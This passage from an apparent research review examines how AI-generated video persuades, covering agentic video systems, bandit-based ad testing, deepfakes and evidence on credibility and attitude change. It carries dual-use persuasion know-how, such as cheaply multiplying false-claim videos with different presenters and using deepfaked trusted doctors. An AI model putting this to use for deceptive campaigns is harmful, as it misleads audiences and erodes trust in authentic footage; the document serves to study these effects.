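The advantage over AutoPVG is less certain. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the difference of 0.16 would have a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each rater gave many answers. The advantages over the three outside systems are at least 0.35 points, which is harder to explain by chance, but two of those systems were built to tell stories. Anim-Director was also easy to beat, since its used-car video left out the comparison with new cars and ended by recommending that viewers buy a car they like.

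The pairwise choices were also inconsistent. The raters judged each pair twice, and the agreement between the two rounds, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.325. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.325 means the two rounds agreed about 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this level of agreement typical for subjective tasks, but it is still a reason not to read much into small differences.

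The raters were native Chinese speakers watching videos in Chinese, so the results may not carry over to other audiences. They reported their own attitudes and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The study did not measure behaviour or lasting change, and it had no control group that watched an unrelated video.

Xiao and colleagues also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, act as an ordinary viewer. CogenPVG's videos moved it an average of 3.27 points from "strongly disagree", to somewhere above "agree", and 1.59 points from neutral. The human raters started from various positions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a short video would win over very few real sceptics so completely. AI judges may be useful for ranking videos, but they poorly predict how many people a video will persuade.

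### What the critics contribute

To find out whether the critics help, Xiao and colleagues removed some or all of them (a test called an ablation) and made new videos for 36 goals. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Version | Persuasiveness | Argument quality | Credibility | Emotional power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All critics | 3.764 | 3.542 | 3.278 | 3.556 |
| No central-route critic | 3.417 | 3.245 | 3.060 | 3.264 |
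| No peripheral-route critics | 3.167 | 3.241 | 3.135 | 2.981 |
| No critics | 3.569 | 3.327 | 2.957 | 3.020 |

The full system scored highest on every measure, but removing all the critics reduced persuasiveness less than removing only some of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the two routes need to be in balance, and that strengthening one alone interferes with the other. Noise is a simpler explanation, given how few videos and raters there were. Their theory also implies that keeping only the critic that checks the arguments should improve argument quality, but that version scored 3.241, slightly below the 3.327 of the version with no critics.

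Every version in the ablation still had researched arguments, pictures and music, so the experiment measured the value of revising them rather than the effect of the two routes themselves. Xiao and colleagues also count caption design as peripheral, although a highlighted price can be an argument, like the endorsers' hair in the shampoo experiment.

### Getting the product right

An advertisement has to show the actual product, but video models often lack information about what it looks like. *AdProducer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on short briefs for 305 products, many of them new or obscure. An AI judge scored how correctly the videos showed each product, and no model scored above 6.3 out of 100. For a gin called Nàdar, one model generated an amber bottle with a red label, but the real bottle is clear with green lettering.

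AdProducer uses a small language model to plan an advertisement before the video generator runs. The model searches the web for facts and official-looking pictures, using at most eight searches or page visits, and then writes a storyboard of at least three shots for a ten-second advertisement. One example was for a gin whose selling point is that producing it removes more carbon than it emits, because it is made from peas. The storyboard therefore went from pea crops to copper stills, then to the carbon figure and the bottle.

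With the generator MiniMax H3, this raised the score for showing the product correctly from 3.5 to 36.5, and the overall score from 17.3 to 51.3. The AI judge that gave these scores also supplied rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to make videos that this judge scores highly. But a second judge, not used in training, also preferred the new videos, and 15 human raters scored their intention to buy at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for MiniMax H3 alone. The comparison favours AdProducer somewhat, because the other systems received no reference pictures. A score of 36.5 also means that the product often still looks wrong. A company with good photographs of its product can avoid much of this problem.

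### One instruction to a general-purpose agent

CogenPVG and AdProducer are research systems built for one job, but by late 2026, general-purpose models could do similar work. The video-maker Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. According to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), the model researched and wrote the script, narrated it in a cloned voice, put an avatar on screen, and edited the result with music and sound effects.

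Some agents make much of the video by writing code. A video is a series of frames, so a program can calculate what each one should contain. To slide a title from the left edge to the middle of a 1,920-pixel screen in two seconds, for example, the program sets its horizontal position to

*x*(*t*) = 480*t* for *t* from 0 to 2 seconds.

To change a price or colour, a user can have the agent edit a few lines of code and leave the rest of the video as it was, whereas a new attempt with a diffusion model may change the whole shot. Code suits charts, animated text and explanations best. For richer pictures, the agent can call an image generator and animate the results. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了* describes how a user called anabology spent five minutes writing instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gave it reference images and access to the image generator Midjourney, and went to bed.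 Twelve hours later, Claude had produced a short dystopian film with consistent characters.

People tend to share their successes, so such examples may make typical results look better than they are. In *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do* (Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 2026), newsletter writers gave Opus 5.5 the same vague request for a promotional video, changing only the name and address of their publication. Of the 21 who scored their videos out of 10, six gave 8 or more, six gave 3 or less, and the median was 6. One writer revised her video and raised her score from 5 to 7.5. Karo concluded that one vague prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video.

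Some tools leave revision to a person. *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a scientific paper into a short video. It suggests an opening line, a script and scenes, which the researcher can change. Eighteen researchers tried it, and they and 100 other viewers compared its videos with those from two automatic services. They found PaperTok's videos more engaging and about as informative, though the researchers wanted finer control over the details. Human review also lets a persuader catch false claims before viewers do.

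Xiao and colleagues measured the time and money needed to make a complete video. CogenPVG took 33.7 minutes and $2.21 in model fees. DirectPVG, the version without the argument stage and critics, took 18.2 minutes and $0.89. These figures exclude the time a person spends checking the video. The planning doesn't depend on one company's model. Xiao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Google's cheaper, open-weight Gemma 4 on 16 goals, and Gemma 4 won three comparisons with GPT-5.4, tied four and lost nine. A persuader whose GPT-5.4 account is closed could therefore continue with a somewhat weaker planner.

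### Producing and testing variants

At about $2 per video, an advertiser can make dozens of versions and see which works best. *MAPS* (2026) describes agents that write a script to suit a particular viewer's preferences, then combine it with product photos to make the video. Only a field trial can show whether this tailoring increases sales.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Director*, automated the search for a good approach. Their system at Google chooses one of three strategies (inform, appeal to a lifestyle, or compare with a rival), one of three ways of telling the story, and one of four visual styles. That makes 36 combinations, which would cost about $80 to produce at CogenPVG's price. Co-Director doesn't try them all. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to find out which pays best without wasting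 too much money on the others. A common solution, which Co-Director uses, is to pick the option with the highest value of

average score so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of videos made so far and *n* is how many of them used that option. The second term is a bonus for options that the system has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten videos, with scores from 0 to 1, the results are:

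| Strategy | Times tried | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 6 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Lifestyle | 3 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| Compare | 1 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 2.75 |

Although the comparison has the lowest average, the system would try it next because one video is too little evidence to reject it. Co-Director keeps separate scores for strategy, storytelling and style, so it needs fewer videos but can miss a strategy that works only with a certain style.

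Co-Director learns to make videos that an AI judge scores highly. The Chinese online retailer JD.com used data from real customers instead. For *CutAgent*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 product advertisements with their click-through rates, the share of showings that led to a click. Software worked out the plan behind each advertisement, such as "capture attention, demonstrate a feature, build trust". A language model then learned to write plans like those of the most successful fifth. In a second round of training, the model wrote eight plans per product, and a scoring formula with 60% of its weight on predicted clicks rewarded the best. A second agent turns the plan into a video by combining existing clips of the product with a synthetic voice, so most of the footage is not AI-generated.

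In a one-week test with 430 products and more than 10 million showings, CutAgent's videos had a click-through rate of 2.21%, compared with 1.03% to 1.98% for the eight alternatives. Most of the improvement came from training on past clicks. The untrained planner achieved 1.12%, and the two rounds of training raised this to 2.05%. Having the software check and correct its own videos, and store past corrections, added another 0.16 percentage points.

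The test also shows that AI judges and small viewer panels can be poor predictors of clicks. AutoCut, an earlier system, had the lowest AI score for building trust and was the least popular of the eight alternatives when 30 people compared their videos with CutAgent's. Yet it had the second-highest click-through rate.

Reliable testing needs a large audience. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, an advertiser must show each version about 80,000 times, or nearly 3 million times for 36 versions. A large retailer can do that in days, but a small shop can't. Changes of opinion are harder to measure, because a click doesn't show what someone believes. Measuring them requires surveys with a control group, which can cost far more than making the video.

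## Which features of a video lead viewers to believe it or agree with it?

Researchers have proposed several features that may make a video persuasive, from looking like a real recording to having a warm presenter. Most of these features predate AI and can appear in any video. AI generators mainly change how much the features cost to produce, which speakers are available, how many versions a persuader can make, and how closely each version fits its audience.

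To show that a feature matters, experimenters have to change it and keep the rest of the video the same. Even then, it may work for a different reason than they expected. Their explanation has better support if the feature also changes the supposed intermediate step, such as a feeling of being with a real person, and that change accounts for the result. Many studies only ask viewers how credible a video seems, which isn't the same as asking whether they agree with it. A viewer can be certain that a politician's speech is genuine and still oppose the policy. *Video may be more believable than text but not necessarily more persuasive* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that MIT researchers found such a difference between belief and persuasion.

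### The realism heuristic

The realism heuristic is a rule of thumb by which people treat footage as a record of an event. Because a camera seems to have been there, the event seems to have happened.

For *Seeing Is Believing* (2021), interviewers in and around the Indian cities of Delhi and Patna showed 180 people one of three false WhatsApp stories as text, audio or video, including one about a factory making rice out of plastic. On a scale from 1 to 7, average credibility was 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. When asked why they believed the story, 26% of the video group mentioned how real it seemed, compared with 15% for text and 10% for audio. One viewer described seeing "the plastic rice being made in front of me".

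The evidence that video is more credible because it feels more real is weaker. Ratings of how real the story felt explained video's advantage only among people who cared little about the topic, not across the whole sample. Those who cared a lot found text and audio more credible, which fits the Elaboration Likelihood Model. But these subgroup results are uncertain because only 60 people saw each format. *Effects of Modality of Misinformation and Debunking on Message Credibility and Memory* found no significant effect of format on credibility, though it tested only one topic.

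Pictures and sound can also help people recognise a fake. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), participants who tried to tell real political speeches from invented ones were right 57% of the time with transcripts and 86% with video and sound. This suggests that viewers don't simply accept footage as a record. However, the same deepfakes were harder to recognise with the best synthetic voices than with a voice actor, so pictures and sound may stop helping as generators improve.

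The heuristic also applies to videos made without AI. One of the Indian videos was a real recording of the politician Arvind Kejriwal, slowed down to make him sound drunk. *Beyond Credibility* distinguishes such "cheapfakes" from deepfakes and from authentic footage presented in a false context. AI removes the need for suitable footage. But it may also weaken the heuristic, because people who know that anyone can generate a scene have less reason to trust a recording. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

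### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in. The theory is that easy messages feel familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment where people read factual statements in either black or yellow ink on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, regardless of whether the statements were true, but they didn't do this for the yellow ones.

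Sound quality can have a similar effect. Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research*, presented the same conference talks and radio interviews in good or poor audio quality. People thought less of the researcher and the research when the sound was poor. The first experiment had only 97 participants, according to USC Today. Michigan Public (2025) describes a later experiment in which hundreds of people heard recordings such as a job interview, and they again thought less of the speaker when the sound was tinny.

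*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in video. An actor explained how viruses work, and Americans rated how easy the video was to process (0 to 100) and how accurate, authentic and believable it was (1 to 7).

The first study, with 333 people, tested a two-minute extract with a moving, semi-transparent copy of the picture laid over it. Average ease fell from 86.7 to 57.2 and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8, as the theory predicts. The second study, with 355 people, used the full seven-and-a-half-minute video with a fainter overlay, a slight echo, or sound that lagged by a second. Credibility averaged 5.87 with the overlay, 6.22 with the echo and 5.81 with the lag. The overlay and lag scores were reliably lower than the echo score, but none of the three differed reliably from the score for the unaltered video.

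The third study, with 365 people, replaced the presenter's face, the narration or both with synthetic versions. Credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64, about half a standard deviation, when both were synthetic. Neither replacement made a reliable difference on its own. Fluency, or how easily viewers processed the video, did not change, so it can't explain the fall. Viewers learned as much about viruses from the synthetic versions as from the original.

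Suspicion is a more likely explanation. The share of viewers who thought the video had been digitally altered rose from 14% to 54%, and these viewers tended to give lower credibility ratings (a correlation of −0.40). The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who already distrust a video may look for faults in it.

These results may not apply to current AI video. The study, run in 2023, used a method that produced faces of 256 by 256 pixels, which were pasted into the original film. A newer generator would leave fewer visible faults, so the loss of credibility might shrink or disappear. The synthetic narration also used a new voice, so some people may have reacted to the change of voice rather than to its being synthetic. All three studies used one lesson by an unknown presenter, and none measured whether viewers changed their opinion on a disputed issue.

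Unfamiliarity can also count against a speaker. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five experiments with 3,684 adults, who rated products lower when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female. Low familiarity best explained the lower ratings, and more exposure can overcome the effect. Unease about synthetic presenters might also fade with exposure. For now, AI probably contributes to fluency mainly by letting small organisations afford clear speech, steady pictures and tidy captions.

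### Emotion

Emotion could persuade viewers in at least two ways. They may transfer a video's mood to its subject, as when cheerful music makes a car seem more appealing. Fear and anger may also give them a reason to act. In *Seeing Is Believing*, the most common reason people gave for wanting to share the false stories was to raise awareness. One person, for example, wanted to protect elderly relatives from plastic rice. These answers fit the second explanation but don't prove that emotion made people want to share.

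It is difficult to change emotion alone. CogenPVG's critics judged emotion and ease of understanding together, so removing them could not separate the effects of the two. Ease of understanding may also be pleasant. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes an experiment in which people's smiling muscles became more active, and their frowning muscles relaxed, after they read three related words. An apparent effect of emotion may therefore be partly an effect of ease of understanding, or the reverse.

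Any film-maker can use music and expressive faces to stir emotion. AI makes it cheap to produce angry and hopeful versions of the same message, but these videos don't necessarily move viewers. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared an AI-generated video with three text formats, with or without pictures, and found that the video did not produce the strongest emotional responses.

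### Expertise and likeability

Viewers who can't check a claim often judge the person making it. In the razor experiment, famous athletes influenced students in this way when the students didn't have to choose a razor. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that people were more likely to judge a written claim true if it came from a credible source. Adding a picture made no difference, although earlier experiments had found that even an uninformative picture, such as one of macadamia nuts beside a claim about macadamia nuts, could make a claim more believable.

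AI changes this mechanism most. An advertiser could always put an actor in a white coat, but a deepfake can show a specific doctor the audience already trusts, without that doctor's consent. *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (2024) argues that such videos can avoid suspicion by combining a trusted expert with the realism heuristic. Viewers who recognise the fake, however, lose their reason to rely on the doctor's expertise.

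Video makers can now adjust a presenter's likeability too. *A deepfake-based study on facial expressiveness and social outcomes* (Renier, Shubham and colleagues, 2024) used deepfakes to control smiling, nodding and gaze, and to test whether earlier findings about the benefits of an expressive face held up. An advertiser could similarly keep the same presenter and script and change only the smile.

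### Social presence

Social presence is the feeling that somebody warm and responsive is there, even when the viewer knows the presenter is software. In theory, this feeling makes the presenter seem more credible, which makes the information seem more trustworthy and viewers more willing to use it.

In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) tested this chain in China with an AI-generated video about sleep. They recruited 540 people and analysed 536 responses. Half saw a stylised avatar that mostly stood with its arms at its sides. The other half saw a more realistic presenter who gestured, greeted viewers and spoke to them directly. Both versions gave the same health advice and showed an "AI-generated" label throughout.

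The human-like version increased social presence, accounting for about 23% of the variation in how much of it people reported. People who felt more social presence also rated the presenter as more credible, and people who gave higher credibility ratings trusted the information more. The human-like version had no detectable effect on trust beyond the one through social presence and credibility (estimate −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.11).

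Random assignment supports only the first link, from the human-like version to social presence. The others are correlations between answers that people gave at the same time, and someone who enjoyed the video may have given high marks throughout. The versions differed in realism, gestures and wording, and the human-like one was 28 seconds longer, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered. Every version carried the AI label, so it can't show the label's effect either. It measured what people intended to do with the advice, not whether their sleep improved.

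Human presenters can create social presence without avatars or branching videos. But avatars make it available in every language and at any hour, and branching videos can respond to a viewer's choices.

### Narrative absorption

A story can absorb viewers so much that they stop arguing with it. Green and Appel (2024) describe this state as a combination of attention, emotion and mental imagery, and say it may reduce resistance to persuasion.

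Stories can persuade people. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 comparisons between film, television or radio stories and either no message or an unrelated one. The stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21. Across all outcomes, the effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where it was not clearly different from zero. The effect may be larger in laboratories because participants have to watch and can't look away as they could at home.

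This doesn't show that absorption is the cause, since stories also contain information. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in 14 comparisons between stories and non-narrative messages with the same content. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found that stories were more persuasive overall, but the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics.

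Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, estimated how much absorption contributes. Immediately after exposure, stories were 0.14 standard deviations more persuasive than non-narrative messages. The part that runs through absorption is the effect of stories on absorption multiplied by the effect of absorption on persuasion:

0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

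Absorption thus accounted for only about 7% of the advantage. The estimate is imprecise because only seven studies measured absorption. For stories in audio or video, the advantage over non-narrative messages was just 0.08, which could be due to chance.

The best reason to use a story may therefore be that people choose to watch stories. AI makes characters, costumes and locations cheaper to produce, but a character whose face changes between shots may remind viewers that the video is artificial.

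### Repetition

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, probably because it feels familiar and is easier to process. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, repetition strongly increased belief, in addition to the effect of a credible source. People were less likely to believe a claim after seeing a contradictory version of it, so familiarity with the topic alone is not enough to increase belief. These experiments used written statements, and repeated videos may have a different effect.

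AI can make it easier to repeat a claim many times. For NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora*, analysts asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had spread in autumn 2025. It produced 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. At CogenPVG's cost, a persuader could make ten videos of the same claim, each with a different presenter, for about $20. Viewers might mistake the presenters for independent sources, so the claim would seem widely accepted as well as familiar. But viewers may not see more than one of the videos.

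### Fit with the viewer

Viewers also compare a video with what they already believe. In every format of the Indian experiment, over 70% of people cited earlier experience to explain their judgement of the story. Some believed the video of Kejriwal because they thought politicians always want votes, and some believed in plastic rice because they had heard of other adulterated food.

The effect of fluency may reverse when viewers don't want a video's message to be true. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that when something is easy to process, people evaluate it more favourably if it supports a belief they prefer, and less favourably if it supports one they dislike. A very clear video about lung cancer might therefore irritate a smoker more than a confusing one.

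Broadcasters have always chosen messages to suit their audiences, but each advertisement had to work for thousands of people. Systems such as MAPS can write a separate script for each viewer if the persuader knows enough about that viewer. The Indian experiment can't show how much this would help, because it randomized the format but not the match between story and viewer. To measure the benefit of tailoring, researchers would have to show some people a video made for them and others a video made for someone else.

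## Is AI-generated video more persuasive than text or conventional video?

Video changes attitudes slightly more than text with the same content, but experiments have not clearly shown that generating the video with AI makes it more persuasive. AI's clearest advantage is its low cost, which lets a company send every customer a different video. AI systems that hold a conversation, even in text, seem to change attitudes more than a short video does, though researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

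### Believing a video and agreeing with it

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 real political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, each person was randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

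The researchers asked about belief and agreement separately. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, viewers said how sure they were that he had actually said this, and then whether they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
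|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video vs transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video vs transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share, video vs transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video vs transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript vs nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If answers follow a bell curve and we paired random viewers with random readers, the viewer would be more certain that the event happened in about 58 of 100 pairs. The viewer would agree more with the political advertisements in only 52 of 100. Among all 72 clips, video's largest advantage over text for agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage for belief. The results did not differ consistently by age, party or political knowledge.

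Video's advantage in being believed may matter more when the footage is supposed to be evidence than when someone on screen is making an argument. Viewers who believe a politician's filmed confession have a reason to condemn her, whereas being sure that Sanders wants free college is no reason to agree with him. Wittenberg and colleagues could not test this possibility because they used only authentic clips.

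Their comparison may overstate video's advantage, because few people would choose to read an annotated transcript, and a well-written article might have persuaded more people. It may also understate the advantage, because participants had to pay attention to whatever they received, while people scrolling through social media may stop for a video and skip a text. The researchers measured opinions straight after each message, so they could not tell how long the difference lasts.

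Conventional video has also done well in a longer health programme. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested two versions of an online programme to prevent obesity among Dutch adults. Users of the video version had a lower body mass index and ate fewer calories than a control group, while users of the text version ate fewer calories but didn't have a significantly lower body mass index. Neither version increased physical activity. This is some evidence that video can change behaviour more than text, but a significant result for one version and not the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

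### Tests of AI-generated and misleading video

*Let's Get Reel* tested how AI-generated video affects opinions about foreign policy. The video's effect on policy preferences was indistinguishable from that of a long plain text and marginally weaker than that of a long text with AI-generated images, although the researchers had expected the video to have the largest effect. All three did better than a short text on every measure except attentiveness. The amount of information in the message therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it was a video. Adding a few pictures to a good text is cheaper than making a video and may be as effective.

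Deepfakes might have a greater advantage because they add a person who seems to vouch for the claim. *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, by Lee and Hameleers, tested this with 308 Americans in May 2021. One group read a Facebook post from an invented source, Medical News, which falsely said that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer and attributed the claim to an invented World Health Organization doctor. Another group watched a 38-second video in which the doctor explained the same claim. The researchers made the video by filming an assistant and swapping in a real doctor's face. A control group watched a clip about a meteor shower.

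On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the false claims averaged 3.10 after the deepfake, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 in the control group. The difference between the deepfake and the text was statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusted for false beliefs about cancer that people held before the experiment (*p* = 0.048), but not without that adjustment (*p* = 0.122). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

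The adjustment is legitimate. People's earlier false beliefs had a correlation of 0.56 with their later ones, so the earlier beliefs account for about 31% of the variation in the later ones (0.56² ≈ 0.31). Removing this variation makes a real effect easier to detect. But a result that is barely significant with one reasonable analysis and not significant with another is weak evidence. With about 100 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations for an unadjusted comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is several times video's advantage in agreement in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

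The deepfake's advantage was also larger among people who said they tried hard to form accurate opinions about health. Their average was 3.41 after the deepfake and 2.51 after the text, while the two averages were almost the same among people who cared less about accuracy. Lee and Hameleers suggest that some people think they are careful but treat a video as proof. The result came from one of four such comparisons and had a *p*-value of 0.04, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

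None of this shows what people did afterwards. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on false health content and treated credibility, changed behaviour and harm to patients as separate outcomes. It found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour.

Whether people find video more credible than text can depend on the topic. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false news stories on two subjects: a missile hitting flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and an invented peace deal between the presidents of Russia and Ukraine. People found text, images and video equally credible for the MH370 story, but they found video more credible than text for the Ukraine story.

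Some of this study's findings apply to AI video only by analogy, because Hameleers and van der Meer used AI to make still images, while their videos were real footage in a false context. Plausible footage of two presidents is also easier to find than footage of a missing aeroplane, which may explain the difference between the topics. AI could remove that obstacle by generating footage of anything. Real but misleading footage doesn't always help, though. In two experiments with 874 and 733 people, reported in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) found that deceptively edited videos were no more credible than false texts or images.

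Credibility ratings also don't fully measure persuasion. According to *Beyond Credibility*, content that people don't find credible can still affect what they believe, as fiction does. A video and a text with the same credibility score might therefore affect beliefs differently.

Direct comparisons between AI-generated and conventional video are rarer, and they don't favour AI. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, viewers rated the official almost equally guilty after the deepfake and after the unedited film. Wegmann and colleagues found that a lesson became less credible when both the face and the voice were synthetic, though the technology they used is now old. These results suggest that AI video will at best persuade as well as filmed video, which would still be valuable to a persuader if the AI version costs much less.

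### Personalised video advertisements

Low cost matters most when every viewer gets a different video. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalised AI videos on WhatsApp with 21,328 existing customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly household products. They randomly assigned customers to receive a personalised AI video, a personalised image with text, or a video that was the same for everyone.

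The AI videos showed an avatar of the company's brand ambassador, made from 10 to 15 minutes of real footage. The avatar greeted customers by name and mentioned products that suited their earlier purchases. Someone who had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, might hear about a new range of cleaning sheets. The company's marketing team wrote the messages, and the software matched the avatar's voice and face to them.

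*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that the click-through rate for the AI videos was 9.4 percentage points higher than for the images and 6.5 points higher than for the generic video. These are large differences for advertising. The best system in the JD.com test had a click-through rate of 2.21%, although WhatsApp messages to existing customers naturally get more clicks than ads in an online shop.

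The brief also estimates the cost of using a celebrity. Hiring one to record the original footage and building the avatar costs about $120,000, and each personalised video then adds about $1. For *n* videos, the cost per video in dollars is therefore roughly

120,000 / *n* + 1.

This comes to $13 per video for 10,000 videos and $2.20 per video for 100,000. Having the celebrity record each message would cost about $120 per video, or $12 million for 100,000. Below about 1,000 videos, the avatar saves no money. The researchers call these figures rough, and the figures exclude costs such as managing customer data. A company that uses an employee or an invented presenter would save money with far fewer videos.

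The experiment had no group that received the same personal message from a filmed human, so it can't show that AI video is more persuasive than conventional video. The advantage over the generic video could come from the greeting and the choice of product, or from surprise. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* points out that each customer received only one advertisement and that the effect may wear off once such videos become common.

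### What a click measures

Clicks are a poor measure of persuasion because they can overstate or understate it. One customer may click because it is strange to hear a brand ambassador say her name, then close the page. Another may be convinced that the cleaning sheets are worth trying and buy them a week later without clicking. Clicking is also free, so it is weak evidence that someone would pay, and it doesn't show whether they believe, for example, that the product is good for the environment.

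Changed attitudes don't necessarily lead to more serious actions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most. In a second study, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. People may sign because somebody asks them at the right moment, whether or not they have learned anything.

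Emotion doesn't guarantee action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised letters about climate change, written by AI as if from the future. The letters increased empathy, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

Personalisation was less successful on Meta's other platforms than on WhatsApp. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write advertisements for four demographic groups. The models adapted the tone, added themes relevant to the group, or emphasised different parts of the source material. The personalised texts didn't significantly increase engagement, and some strategies reduced it in some groups. People's opinions of the advertisements in surveys sometimes differed from how they behaved online.

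These two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether personalisation needs video. The WhatsApp videos used a customer's name and purchases, while the Meta advertisements were aimed at whole groups of people. The Indian customers already knew the company and received a private message, which is harder to ignore than a post in a feed. Meta's software also decides who sees an advertisement. The wording alone shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, so different versions may have reached different people. To isolate the effect of video, researchers would have to send the same personal message to similar customers as text, as AI video and as conventional video.

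### Conversations and avatars

A video gives every viewer the same reasons in the same order, while a chatbot can answer a particular person's objection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had them discuss it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

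No experiment here compared these conversations with video advertisements, so any comparison is rough. Wittenberg and colleagues' clips shifted agreement by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. This figure combines the effect of the transcript with the extra effect of video. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the shift is 4 to 6 points, less than half the effect of the AI conversations. But the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable. The clips were also much shorter, so a good clip may well persuade more per minute of the audience's time.

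The amount of information probably explains part of the difference. The AI models wrote about 294 words per reply, or nearly 1,800 over six replies, while a narrator speaking at a normal pace says about 75 words in a 30-second advertisement. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than coached debaters. The limited version still shifted attitudes by nearly 10 points with a few hundred words. Its ability to respond to each person may account for some of that shift, although the experiment didn't test this separately.

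Avatars can combine a conversation with a face and voice. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested such avatars with 576 Americans. Some people talked aloud with an avatar about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes. The avatar was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary woman. Others typed to a text chatbot or had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as soap and snacks. The table shows the results, with differences adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

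| Group | Change in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Difference from no conversation | Difference about two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | 0.49* | 0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | 0.61* | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | 0.48* | 0.29 |
| Ordinary woman | +0.94 | 0.40* | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | – | – |

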